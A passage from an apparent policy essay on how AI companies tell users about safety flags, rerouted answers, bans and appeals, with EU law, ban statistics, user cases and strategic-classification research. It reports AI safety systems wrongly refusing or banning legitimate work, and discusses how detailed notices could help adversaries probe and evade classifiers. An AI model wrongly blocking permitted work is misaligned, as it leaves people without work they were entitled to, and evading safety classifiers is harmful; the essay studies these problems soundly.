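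Deterrence messages are closer to ChatGPT's new warnings. Prichard and colleagues (2022) set up a fake website that advertised "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for abuse material, and randomly assigned 419 visitors to see one of several warnings or none. Warned visitors were less likely to try to enter. Messages about the law and police tracing worked better than messages about harm to the viewer. The researchers could not follow visitors who turned back, so some may have gone elsewhere. Scanlan and colleagues (2024) evaluated warnings and a chatbot that Pornhub showed to people in the UK who searched for abuse material. Such searches fell during the trial, but it had no randomised comparison group, so it is hard to be sure how much of the fall the messages caused.

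A large experiment with chatbots gives less reason for optimism. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to contact people whose comments the moderators had removed as toxic. Of the 893 people who agreed to take part, some talked to a chatbot that tried to change their behaviour, and the rest, the control group, had no conversation. The chatbots' approaches included storytelling, appeals to the community's norms and questions that encouraged people to examine their own behaviour.

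Many of the conversations went well. About a fifth of participants reflected on what they had done, and some expressed remorse. Yet over the following month, the participants' toxic behaviour did not differ significantly from that of the control group. Only 12 percent of the people the researchers contacted had responded, so the participants were probably more willing to listen than most. Foote and colleagues also found that people with a more hostile history were less likely to have a constructive conversation, so the chatbots may have mainly reached those who needed them least.

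These chatbots tried to reform people some time after the event, whereas a notice in ChatGPT appears during the attempt, when the user can still stop. The Twitter prompts and the deterrence messages are therefore better guides, and they suggest that a warning has a modest effect at the moment it appears. That effect may not carry over to a private conversation with an AI system. On Twitter and Reddit, a reminder of the community's rules may work because other people see what users post and users care about their opinion, but a chatbot user has no audience. The user may also have a legitimate purpose, such as testing the security of their own software, in which case a change in behaviour would be a loss.

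### When silence is justified

The main argument against telling users about flags is the risk of false positives. If almost all flags are wrong, notices will interrupt and worry many people for no reason. A novelist who keeps seeing safety messages may start avoiding dark subjects, and a person in distress may stop confiding in anyone. Users may also learn to click past warnings, including the few that matter.

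But false positives are an even better reason to tell users about a changed answer. At the error rate in the worked example, a company that silently switched to a weaker model after every flag would give about 100 innocent people a worse answer for each dangerous user it avoided alerting. Some of them would rely on it. A pharmacist may accept a wrong figure for a toxic dose, or a programmer may ship code with a flaw that the stronger model would have caught. If they had known about the switch, they could have checked the answer, tried again or gone elsewhere.

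A company can tell users what happened to a flagged message without accusing them of anything. "A different model answered this message" is true even if the flag was wrong, and it implies nothing about the user. A company can show that line on every rerouted reply, as Anthropic does, and save statements about rules and consequences for cases where it has much better evidence. In emotional conversations, it could show the model's name next to the reply and give the reason only to users who open the label. It doesn't need to notify users when a flag changes nothing or only delays the reply by a second or two.

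Explaining why a message was flagged matters most when the user needs the explanation to act. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a Codex user complained that OpenAI's email did not make clear which activity had triggered it. If the complaint is accurate, the email was a poor warning, because an innocent user would not have known what to avoid and would have worried about losing the account.

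Steered answers are the hardest to label. When Anthropic adds instructions to the system prompt after a flag, the same model keeps answering, so the name on the reply doesn't change. Anthropic's statement that all fallbacks are transparent does not cover this. It may be acceptable not to tell a suspected spammer, because the company wants the spam to fail and a notice would invite another attempt. The tutor could tell the pupil that it has left out some details for safety. The pupil could then write the scene without naming the cleaning product, and would have no reason to think that anyone suspected a real poisoning.

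## Telling users why an account was restricted, and letting them appeal

A user whose account is closed can lose years of conversations, prepaid credit and the tools a whole team works with, while a user whose message is refused loses one answer. A company also has more time to explain a ban than a refusal, because it can review the case first. Users can therefore reasonably expect a proper explanation of a ban and a way to challenge a mistake.

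### Rules written for social media

The usual standards for explaining account restrictions to users come from social media. In 2018 a group of human rights organisations and academics launched *The Santa Clara Principles*, a voluntary code for companies that remove users' posts or suspend their accounts. Twelve major companies have endorsed it, including Apple, Facebook and Google. A coalition that included Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation developed an expanded version in 2020 and 2021.

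Under the code, a company that acts against a user should tell them which content led to the action, which clause that content broke and how the company found it. The notice should also explain how to appeal, and the user should still be able to read it after losing the account. Someone who took no part in the first decision should review the appeal, consider anything the user adds and explain the result. Companies can make exceptions, for example for spam, if they publish them.

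Under the code, companies should also use automated systems to help suspend accounts only when they have good reason to trust the systems' accuracy, even if people check the results. A classifier like the one in the worked example, with 99 percent of its flags wrong, would be hard to defend under that standard.

The EU made similar ideas binding in its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Three of its articles matter most to a banned user.

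Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. A hosting service must give a user a statement of reasons if it removes their material, makes it less visible or suspends their account because the material is illegal or breaks the service's terms. In the statement, the service must explain what the restriction covers, how long it lasts, what facts it is based on, and whether automated tools detected the material or made the decision. It must also name the law or contract clause, explain why the material breaks it, and tell the user how to contest the decision. The service must be as specific as it reasonably can.

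Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months after learning of a decision to complain to the platform for free. It applies only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' material to the public, and it exempts small companies. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, so a platform can't leave the decisions entirely to software.

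Article 21 lets users of the same platforms take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports more than 24,000 disputes over social media decisions in the year to March 2026, more than half of them eligible. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, account suspensions were among the most common subjects, and the centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month of that period as in the first.

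### Whether the EU rules cover a chatbot

These articles are easy to apply to a social network, but lawyers can read them in at least two ways for a chatbot. The Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT and Claude store conversations and uploaded files, and the definition doesn't require that anyone else can see them. The Act's preamble gives file storage as an example of hosting. On this broad reading, a private prompt is information that the user provides, so a company that closes an account because of a prompt owes the user a statement of reasons.

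On the narrow reading, a chatbot mainly generates text and stores conversations only so they can continue. Legislators wrote the Act for companies that carry other people's material, but a chatbot writes half of the conversation itself. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is closer to this view, because it treats only "some aspects" of Claude.ai as covered and leaves the rest out of the data. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, by contrast, lists the ChatGPT chat interface among the services it covers, along with ChatGPT's search function and others. That looks like the broad reading, though reporting on a service doesn't commit OpenAI to every duty in the Act.

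Even on the broad reading, Articles 20 and 21 do not cover purely private chats, because nobody shares them with the public. ChatGPT does make some user material public, through links to shared conversations and a store of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build for others. OpenAI writes in its letter that users can challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20, but does not specify whether these include bans over private chats.

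A refusal is even harder to fit under Article 17. The prompt usually stays in the user's history, so the company has removed nothing and only declined to write something new. A user could argue that a refusal suspends part of the service, which Article 17 covers, but then the company would have to send a formal statement for every declined request, including those declined only because the model classified the question as unwise. A feature lock or a 24-hour suspension fits the wording much better, and the clearest fit is ChatGPT's removal of the flagged conversation after a child-safety warning.

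The table shows how much depends on the choice of reading. The entries are interpretations, since the Act does not mention chatbots.

| What the company does | Statement of reasons if stored chats count as hosting | Statement of reasons if only public features count |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses one message | Probably not | No |
| Deletes a private conversation | Yes | No |
| Disables a link to a shared conversation | Yes | Yes |
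| Closes an account over private prompts | Yes | Arguable, since the user also loses the public features |
| Closes an account because the user lives in an unsupported country | Probably not, since the ground is not the user's material | Probably not |

The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search features in the six months to September. The extra duties, which include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers, apply from January 2027, so OpenAI is still preparing for them in December 2026.

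None of those duties requires a service to give a banned user a reason or an appeal. Articles 17, 20 and 21 apply to hosts and platforms, and a search engine can be neither. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the decision is based on ChatGPT's search function and leaves open whether the chat function will be designated separately. They compare this to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. OpenAI would then have to assess the risks the chat function poses to users' rights, which could reasonably include wrongful bans.

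The gap matters because many people use ChatGPT mainly for work. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine*, describes using it every day for thinking, writing and analysis, and never for search. If OpenAI closed such a user's account, the new designation would give them little direct help.

### Bans and appeals in numbers

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last column below is calculated from the figures in that and earlier editions.

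| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or banned a different mix of accounts. The totals don't show which, because they combine harmful use with breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries. Each account is also counted separately, so a spammer with a thousand accounts adds a thousand times as many bans as a novelist banned over one chapter.

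We also can't tell from the totals how many bans were wrong. Applying the 11 percent success rate to everyone Anthropic banned would give about 1.2 million wrongful bans, which is probably far too high because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But some innocent people give up, so 42,000 may be too low. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the number of bans and appeals for each reason, as *The Santa Clara Principles* recommend, and by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

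Users of large social platforms win appeals much more often than Anthropic's users do. Maynard calculated in *DSA appeals* that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the internal complaints whose outcomes they disclosed for the second half of 2025. A few platforms, such as TikTok and Facebook, account for most of these complaints. Many may concern individual posts, which are less risky to restore than accounts, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic is too strict.

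OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Its reports under the Act cover only the EU, and it publishes the counts in separate spreadsheets that follow an official template. It files some warnings under "suspension", so a reader could easily overestimate how many people lost access. One piece of content can also count several times if OpenAI took several actions on it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports but none for bans or appeals.

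OpenAI does explain in the reports how it makes the decisions. In its report for 2024, it said that all the moderation it began on its own initiative was based on its terms, not on the law. An automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. Staff typically review the individual violations that could lead to a ban, and a person reviews appeals.

### What ban emails tell users

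In April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation* quotes the email in which Anthropic wrote that automated systems had detected a "high volume of signals associated with your account which violate our Usage Policy", that its team had reviewed the signals, and that Belo could appeal through a form.

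That email covers how Anthropic detected the problem and how to appeal. But it leaves out which rule was allegedly broken, what the activity was and when it happened, so Belo could not check whether an employee had done something wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo got its access back after 15 hours. Belo's technology chief, Patricio Molina, wrote that the ban was apparently a false positive. If so, the human review mentioned in the email did not catch the mistake.

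An email can leave it unclear whether the company has banned one person or a whole organisation. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a Hacker News post by alpinisme, describes a similar ban at an agricultural technology company. By the user's account, about 70 employees each received an email that looked like a personal suspension. The user first suspected phishing, then tried to think of something they had done wrong, until colleagues talked to each other. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* now describes a screen that shows members which of their organisations is on hold and lets them request a review.

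OpenAI's emails, as users quote them, give a category of violation such as "Cyber Abuse". That is more useful than a reference to the whole policy but, like the warning email to the Codex user, it doesn't identify the activity. OpenAI asks users who appeal to provide relevant information about the account's activity and explain why the ban was a mistake. Users can't do much of either if they don't know what OpenAI thinks they did.

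Google's notices can be blunt. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse material. Google told the developer that the account "has content that involves a child being sexually abused or exploited". Google was right about the file, but the developer was locked out of the accounts for months despite reporting the dataset to the right organisations.

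### What users lose when nobody explains

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as @log4j for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had been using OpenAI's tools to study the software of a Samsung television they owned, according to *禁令解封！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They also lost about $500 in credit. Eleven days later OpenAI restored access and apologised by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account, but did not mention the television or any change of policy.

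The researcher could have cleared this up by explaining that they owned the television, but the notice did not mention ownership. Other people doing similar work were also affected, because they could not tell whether it was allowed. An OpenAI employee said publicly that the blocks were mostly accidental and that OpenAI had never prohibited reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how it functions). *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that researchers who check what their devices send to manufacturers were moving to AI models they could run on their own computers.

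The stakes are higher when the accusation is more serious. In *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes searching for the word "movie" and the name of a man in a widely reported child abuse case. ChatGPT refused, and the next day OpenAI closed the account for "Child Sexualization Activity". OpenAI rejected a short appeal within minutes and would not accept another. The user writes that they wanted to understand the legal background of the case, and that they lost four years of work and ownership of a workspace their colleagues used.

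This is only the user's side, and OpenAI may have known more than the post reveals. A reviewer could also reasonably have worried that the search was for abuse material. But a briefly worded legal question can look the same as a search for illegal videos, so the user's explanation was the most useful evidence available. The user did not know that the first appeal would be the last chance to give it.

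A final rejection causes further trouble if the company later discovers a fault that affected many accounts. In June 2026 OpenAI confirmed on its status page that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, and it restored access. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, claims that OpenAI did not restore access for people who had already appealed and lost. OpenAI's support staff replied that the company had banned Madbaron's account a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a company that finds such a fault should recheck the appeals it rejected while the fault was active, even if it told those users the decision was final.

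rvarella, in *Account Deactivated*, wrote during the same period that they did not understand the accusation and wanted at least to recover years of work. OpenAI's staff confirmed the ban, declined to explain it and pointed the user to a privacy portal for requesting the data. Anthropic lets most banned users log in and export their data themselves, though it may restrict what they can take depending on the violation. That is a better default, because even a user who deserved the ban may need their accounts or their thesis.

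The users who won their cases quickly tended to have an audience, so the appeal system offers little protection to everyone else. Molina's complaint went viral, and so did a developer's post in November 2026 about a disabled Google account. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it was caused by its systems for detecting hijacked accounts, not by anything the developer had done with AI. Sharma (2026) notes in *A Google account ban just went viral* that the developer could also contact someone at Google DeepMind directly, while most people have only the appeal form.

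### Whether private use deserves more protection

On social media, due process mostly protects what people say to others. There is a good argument that private use of an AI system needs at least as much protection. When a platform removes a public post, readers may notice and object, and the author may have a copy. But nobody else has seen a private chat, and if the AI company closes the user's account over it, the only copy may be in that account. People also tell a chatbot things they would never post, such as half-formed ideas or questions about their health, so a reviewer has more chances to misread them.

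An AI company also usually has less need to hurry than a platform removing a threatening post that is already spreading. A private prompt stays between the user and the company, which can block the answer while it asks the user for an explanation. This argument is weaker if the answer would be dangerous, such as help with building a weapon, or if the user may be about to hurt someone. The company may then need to suspend access at once, but it can still hear the user before making the suspension permanent.

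Companies can reply that they are free to choose their customers and that a banned user can go to a competitor. OpenAI's usage policies reserve "all rights to withhold access where we reasonably believe it necessary" to protect its service, its users or others. Appeals cost money, and detailed reasons may help abusers avoid detection next time. Some restrictions are also unrelated to users' conversations. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports complaints from people who say Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents.

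The reply justifies a company's right to end the relationship well, but does little to justify refusing to explain why. If Anthropic closed those accounts because of where the users live, it could tell them in one sentence, with no risk of helping anyone build a weapon. Users could then correct a mistake, for example if they had moved abroad and kept their old passport. Switching to a competitor also doesn't recover a user's conversation history or remove an accusation of child exploitation from the original company's records.

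The reply is also more convincing when the user loses little. Google says it normally responds to prohibited use of Gemini by warning the user and then disabling only Gemini, so the person keeps their email and photos. A short notice and a simple appeal are enough for someone who loses only a chatbot they had just started using, but someone who loses years of work or is accused of a serious crime should get specific reasons and have a reviewer read their explanation before the decision becomes final.

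### What a usable notice contains

A notice is usable if an innocent person can work out what went wrong and give the company the fact that would change its mind. It needs at least the following:

- The action, the account or organisation it applies to, and how long it lasts.
- The specific rule, in plain words as well as by name.
- The activity, with its date, the product, and enough description for the user to recognise it. A company may need to give less detail to a suspected organised abuser.
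- How the company detected the activity, and whether a person reviewed it before the decision.
- How to appeal, by when, what information would help, and whether the user will get another chance.
- What happens to the user's data, money and shared workspaces.
- A way to check that the notice is genuine.

The last item matters because people fake these notices. BleepingComputer's *Viral Claude “Banned and reported to authorities” message isn't real* reports that Anthropic denied sending a message, widely shared on X, that told a Claude user they had been "banned and reported to authorities". A company can solve this by showing the same notice when the user logs in. Whether a notice should mention a real report to the police is a separate question, because mentioning it could interfere with an investigation.

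All of this fits in a short email. For a case like the television researcher's, it might read:

> We have suspended your account until 30 October. On 21 October, you asked Codex to analyse software from a television, which may break our rule against accessing devices without the owner's permission. An automated system flagged the requests, and a member of staff read them. If you own the television or have permission to test it, you can tell us through the appeal page. Someone who was not involved in this decision will read your explanation and answer within three working days. If we reject your appeal, you can send further information. You can still download your data, and your unused credit will remain in your account. Your colleagues' accounts are not affected. You can check that this message is genuine by logging in to your account, where the same notice appears.

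## What a notice teaches people who want to evade the system

If someone breaking into other people's devices received the same notice as the television researcher, they would learn which activity the company had noticed and how, and could try to hide it better next time.

Companies can't completely avoid helping people who want to evade the system, because every visible decision reveals something about where the line lies. A refusal or an ordinary answer shows which side of the line a request fell on. Most honest users see only a few such decisions, while a persistent adversary may collect thousands and compare them. Companies therefore have to weigh how much each added detail in a notice helps an innocent user against how much it helps the adversary.

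### Four levels of detail

The table lists what a notice can contain, starting with the detail that gives away least.

| What the notice contains | What an innocent user can do with it | What an adversary learns |
|---|---|---|
| That the company made a decision, when, and about which request or account | Stop looking for a technical fault, check the answer, appeal | Little that the missing answer or closed account didn't already show |
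| Which rule it concerned | Explain the purpose, prove permission, or accept that the work isn't allowed | Which kind of check reacted |
| Which passage triggered it | Find a cause they had overlooked | What the classifier reacts to |
| The score or threshold | Very little | How close the attempt came to passing |

Users get most of the fairness benefit from knowing that the company made a decision and which rule it applied. The television researcher could have cleared up the mistake with just the name of the rule. Knowing which line of the request triggered the classifier would have added little, and a score would have added nothing, since no user can usefully argue that a 0.91 should have been a 0.84. A threshold may still be unreasonable, but an auditor who sees many cases can judge that far better than a single user can.

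Knowing which passage was flagged matters more when the user didn't write it, because rereading their own message won't reveal the problem. The company could say that the cause was "a file you attached" without quoting it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave out the details that would help an adversary most. OpenAI's notice about extra biology and cybersecurity checks doesn't include the flagged passage or a score. Anthropic gives slightly more information to a developer whose request it blocks. According to its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the response includes a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation that refers to the usage policy.

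### Changing behaviour to pass a test

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and "Contestant" may then change what Jury sees, though this takes money or effort. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school chose pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

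In the model, acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. Contestant will change from x to y only if the cost, c(x, y), is less than 2. Jury can use this to predict who will change and set a stricter rule to compensate. Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

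The spam example also shows why some rules are safer to reveal than others. Knowing that a filter looks for malware links doesn't help a spammer much, because removing the link defeats the purpose of the message. Other rules rely on incidental behavior that people can easily change. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives the example of a hideout that only gang members use. Being seen there is excellent evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves. A signal that links a group of abusive accounts may stop working just as easily once it is revealed, so a company has good reason to keep it secret even during an appeal.

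Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The system measures an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to detect.
- The disclosed detail concerns something people can change.
- Changing it costs them less than they gain.
- The change improves their result without making them more deserving.

Wording is easy to change, so a notice that quotes the flagged passage or gives a score can readily meet all four conditions. Naming a broad rule usually doesn't, because knowing that a company restricts help with cyberattacks doesn't tell anyone how it recognises requests for that help.

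Cofone and Strandburg also warn that companies can use gaming as an excuse to hide a badly designed system. They consider gaming a weak reason for secrecy when a system makes very many mistakes, because people who learn the rule may use it to escape wrongful decisions. In the earlier worked example, about 100 innocent users would benefit for each dangerous one. But that comparison doesn't account for how much harm each user could do. If the one dangerous user is trying to build a biological weapon, secrecy about the details may be worth the inconvenience to the other 100.

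### How hiding a rule can make decisions worse

Hardt and colleagues wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions, though they accepted that secrecy might sometimes be necessary. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, raised a different objection, that honest people also adapt to rules and may guess wrongly if the rules are secret.

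Suppose an AI company lets people apply for fewer restrictions on security work and scores their evidence of a legitimate purpose from 0 to 100. The scores of 100 honest applicants are spread evenly from 50 to 99, and 100 dishonest applicants all score below 50. Anyone can add up to 20 points with extra paperwork, but adding more isn't worth the effort.

If the company published a pass mark of 50, a dishonest applicant with 35 points could get in. It therefore sets the mark at 70, which an honest applicant with 50 points can just reach. A dishonest applicant with 49 can reach only 69. If everyone knows the mark, the company makes no mistakes. The table shows what happens if it hides the mark and applicants guess.

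| Mark that applicants believe in | What honest applicants do | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 70, the real mark | The 40 below 70 add enough paperwork to pass | 0 |
| 65 | Those below 65 stop at 65, and the rest add nothing | 40 |
| 80 | The 20 below 60 give up, and those from 60 to 79 work up to 80 | 20 |

No dishonest applicant gets in under any of these guesses, so hiding the mark adds no security. Hiding it only raises the error rate, from zero to 20 percent of the 200 applicants if they guess 65 and to 10 percent if they guess 80. Ghalme and colleagues call this increase the price of opacity. In the last row, another 20 honest applicants who had already passed do paperwork they didn't need.

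Secrecy looks better if the company hides a mark of 50 instead. As long as nobody guesses it or adds paperwork, every honest applicant passes without extra effort and every dishonest one fails. But if the mark leaks, dishonest applicants with 30 points or more can get in. The company is relying on the mark staying secret, and a persistent adversary is the most likely to discover it. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors, so their result is a warning about secrecy and doesn't prove that openness is always better.

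A test of this idea used 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper and simulated applicants who inferred the lender's rule from other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few results, and by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When applicants had little information, roughly half of the deserving ones lost loans they would have got under a published rule. One simulated applicant would have got the loan without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been unsuccessful, so she altered her application and lost the loan.

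The simulated borrowers each prepare one application, but someone trying to evade a safety system can make repeated attempts and may do enormous harm by succeeding once. The result therefore supports publishing the conditions of an access programme much more strongly than it supports publishing the threshold of a biology classifier.

### Why banks may not tell customers about a report

US banks face a much stricter rule than AI companies. Under section 5318(g)(2) of title 31 of the U.S. Code, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the government may not tell anyone involved about the report or reveal anything that would show that the report was made. The ban extends to former employees, contractors and government officials who know about the report. *Regulators Clarify*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that "tipping off" is banned because a warned suspect could destroy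 evidence, move the money or flee.

This secrecy harms innocent customers. *Understanding Debanking*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a customer who gets 30 days to collect their money and find another bank, with no explanation. Customers can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about. The statute also protects the bank from liability for not telling the customer about the report. The Cato Institute wants Congress to repeal the confidentiality laws, though that would also let banks warn real money launderers.

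Some of the silence went further than the law required. Banks may discuss suspicious transactions and account closures with customers if they don't reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) or plan to. Five federal agencies made this clear in September in the *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury unit that receives SARs. Anthony (2026), also at the Cato Institute, had overstated the rule in January by writing that the law requires banks to keep customers in the dark about closed accounts. According to Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)*, a bank may even tell a customer that it closed the account over suspected fraud.

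The statement didn't change the law or oblige banks to explain anything. Pratt (2026) argues for such a duty in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*. A duty would help customers whose banks find it easier to say nothing, but it would need an exception for explanations that would reveal a report.

The comparison with bank rules against tipping off customers holds best when an AI company has referred a user to the police, because a warning could then harm an investigation. Most flags lead to no referral, so there is no outside investigation to protect, and secrecy mainly protects the classifier and perhaps the company's reputation. An AI company that uses tipping off as a reason to explain nothing claims more secrecy than the law requires of banks.

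Banks also have to make sure that silence doesn't reveal a report. If a bank explained every account closure except those that followed a report, customers could infer the report from the missing explanation. An AI company has the same problem if it tells some banned users that it hasn't contacted the police, because users who aren't told this can infer that it has. It is safer to explain bans the same way to everyone and leave referrals out of the notice.

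### Giving some of the detail

A company can often give an innocent user useful information without helping an adversary much. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows theoretically that releasing some information about a rule can help qualified people pass without giving unqualified people enough to do the same.

The simplest way is to name a broad category and publish examples of what it covers. Anthropic says that its cybersecurity checks may react to penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) but that users can still scan source code for vulnerabilities, which helps security engineers plan their work. A category can also be too broad. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a check for suspected child sexual abuse images that returns only a code for prohibited content. This makes sense for a real abuse image,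 since the sender has no legitimate way to revise it. But a developer whose customer uploaded a harmless family photo would not know what the photo was suspected of showing. Where EU law requires a statement of reasons, such a code would probably not be specific enough.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, tested a related idea by telling simulated users that one of several rules would apply, without saying which. On data designed to illustrate the effect, accuracy rose from 88.4 percent with one known rule to 99.2 percent with three possible ones. Hiding only the pass mark had a limited effect, because users still knew what the score measured. However, the simulated users were cautious and changed their behaviour only if the change would satisfy every possible rule. An adversary who can try again after each refusal has less reason to be cautious, so the gain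 in accuracy may be smaller against the people companies worry about most.

Delay makes it harder to connect a decision with the action that caused it. This can work for bans but not for refusals, which users notice at once. A company could block dangerous answers immediately and close the account a week later, along with other accounts from the same investigation. It could also group lesser notices, for example by telling a user on Friday that six requests that week had triggered the cybersecurity rule. An innocent programmer would recognise the project, but an adversary would not learn which six requests they were. However, the programmer may waste several days before learning about the problem.

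It is a bad idea to delay announcing changes to the rules themselves. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who know only earlier versions of a rule and adapt to those. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than if it had revealed the current rule. A company can therefore hold back the details of a single case for a while, but it should announce promptly when it stops allowing a kind of work.

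A company could also tell more to users whose identity it has checked. Anthropic already has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These loosen restrictions or give access to more capable models, but a company could use the same checks to decide who may see which passage triggered a flag. A hospital laboratory that misused the information would be easy to identify and would lose its access. However, independent researchers and students may not qualify, although they often have nobody to ask. In the loan simulation, too, secrecy did the most harm to people with few contacts.

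A company can also withhold the details until a user appeals. When OpenAI repeatedly blocks a user's permitted requests, it asks the user to send the exact safety message, the time and, if available, the request ID. Staff can then look up the case without showing the user a score. If the user's explanation is convincing but incomplete, staff could reveal the flagged passage and ask about it. Collecting thousands of details this way would be slow for an adversary, because each one would require a plausible story and a staff member's attention. The first notice still has to name the rule, or an innocent user won't know what to explain.

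Some details may be too sensitive to disclose even in an appeal. Cofone and Strandburg suggest showing them to an oversight body instead, much as a magistrate examines the grounds for a search warrant. The user would still not see the evidence, but someone outside the company could check that it exists and supports the decision.

### Charging for refused requests

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks. This approach works differently because it doesn't hide anything. In terms of Hardt and colleagues' model, the charge makes each attempt more expensive, so fewer are worth making.

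If a refused request cost two cents, a biologist with ten mistaken refusals a month would pay 20 cents, while someone who had a million requests refused while studying the classifier would pay $20,000. That would discourage a hobbyist, but a rival company trying to copy the model's reasoning might treat it as a business expense, and someone using a stolen card would not pay at all. A legitimate customer, such as a drug company whose software automatically resends every blocked request, may also get a bill like an attacker's.

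Customers may reasonably object to paying for refusals. In *Issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that Google charged for refusals from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro had blocked unsafe prompts for free. The user also said that the response contained no data showing that a safety filter had acted. If so, a developer could pay for a mistaken flag without knowing that the request had been flagged. Anthropic at least tells developers that it has blocked a request and under which category.

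Charging for refused requests also earns the company a little money from its own mistakes. To reassure customers, it could publish its false-positive rates, which Cofone and Strandburg consider safe to disclose because people can't use them to game the system. It could also refund the charge when a reviewer finds that a refusal was wrong. Refunds would barely weaken the deterrent, since few attackers would want a reviewer to look closely at their requests.

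## Passing flags between the developer and the model provider

The tutoring company in the earlier example knows the pupil and the homework, but it may not learn why OpenAI stopped an answer. OpenAI can compare the question with traffic from thousands of other applications, but it doesn't know who asked. Each company has part of the information needed to judge the flag, so they have to decide how much to tell each other.

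### How OpenAI's safety identifiers work

The tutoring company gives each pupil a code and sends it with every request that pupil makes. The code is usually a hash of the pupil's username or email address, though OpenAI suggests a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. The same address always produces the same hash, so OpenAI can recognise a returning pupil without seeing the address.

A hashed email address can still be identified. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, and OpenAI has the addresses of many ChatGPT users. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation, or by using random codes and keeping the list of names to itself. Either method also stops OpenAI from recognising the same person in two applications. This protects privacy, but it also lets someone banned from one application start again in another with a clean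 record. For a school tutor, privacy probably matters more.

Developers can also lose track of a user by accident. OpenAI doesn't carry the code over between its text, image and voice interfaces, so a developer who adds a voice feature to a tutoring app has to send the code through the voice interface too.

The table shows what would happen if OpenAI's classifier treated the coffee question as a chemical risk and the pupil kept asking similar ones.

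| What OpenAI does | What the tutoring company receives | What the pupil sees |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back an answer while it runs more checks | A response that starts late | A loading spinner |
| Stops the request because a check failed | A response with no text | No answer |
| Blocks the pupil's code after a high-confidence violation | An "identifier blocked" error on each later request | Whatever the company chooses to show |
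| Cuts off the company after repeated violations | A warning email, then errors for everyone | A tutor that has stopped working in every school |

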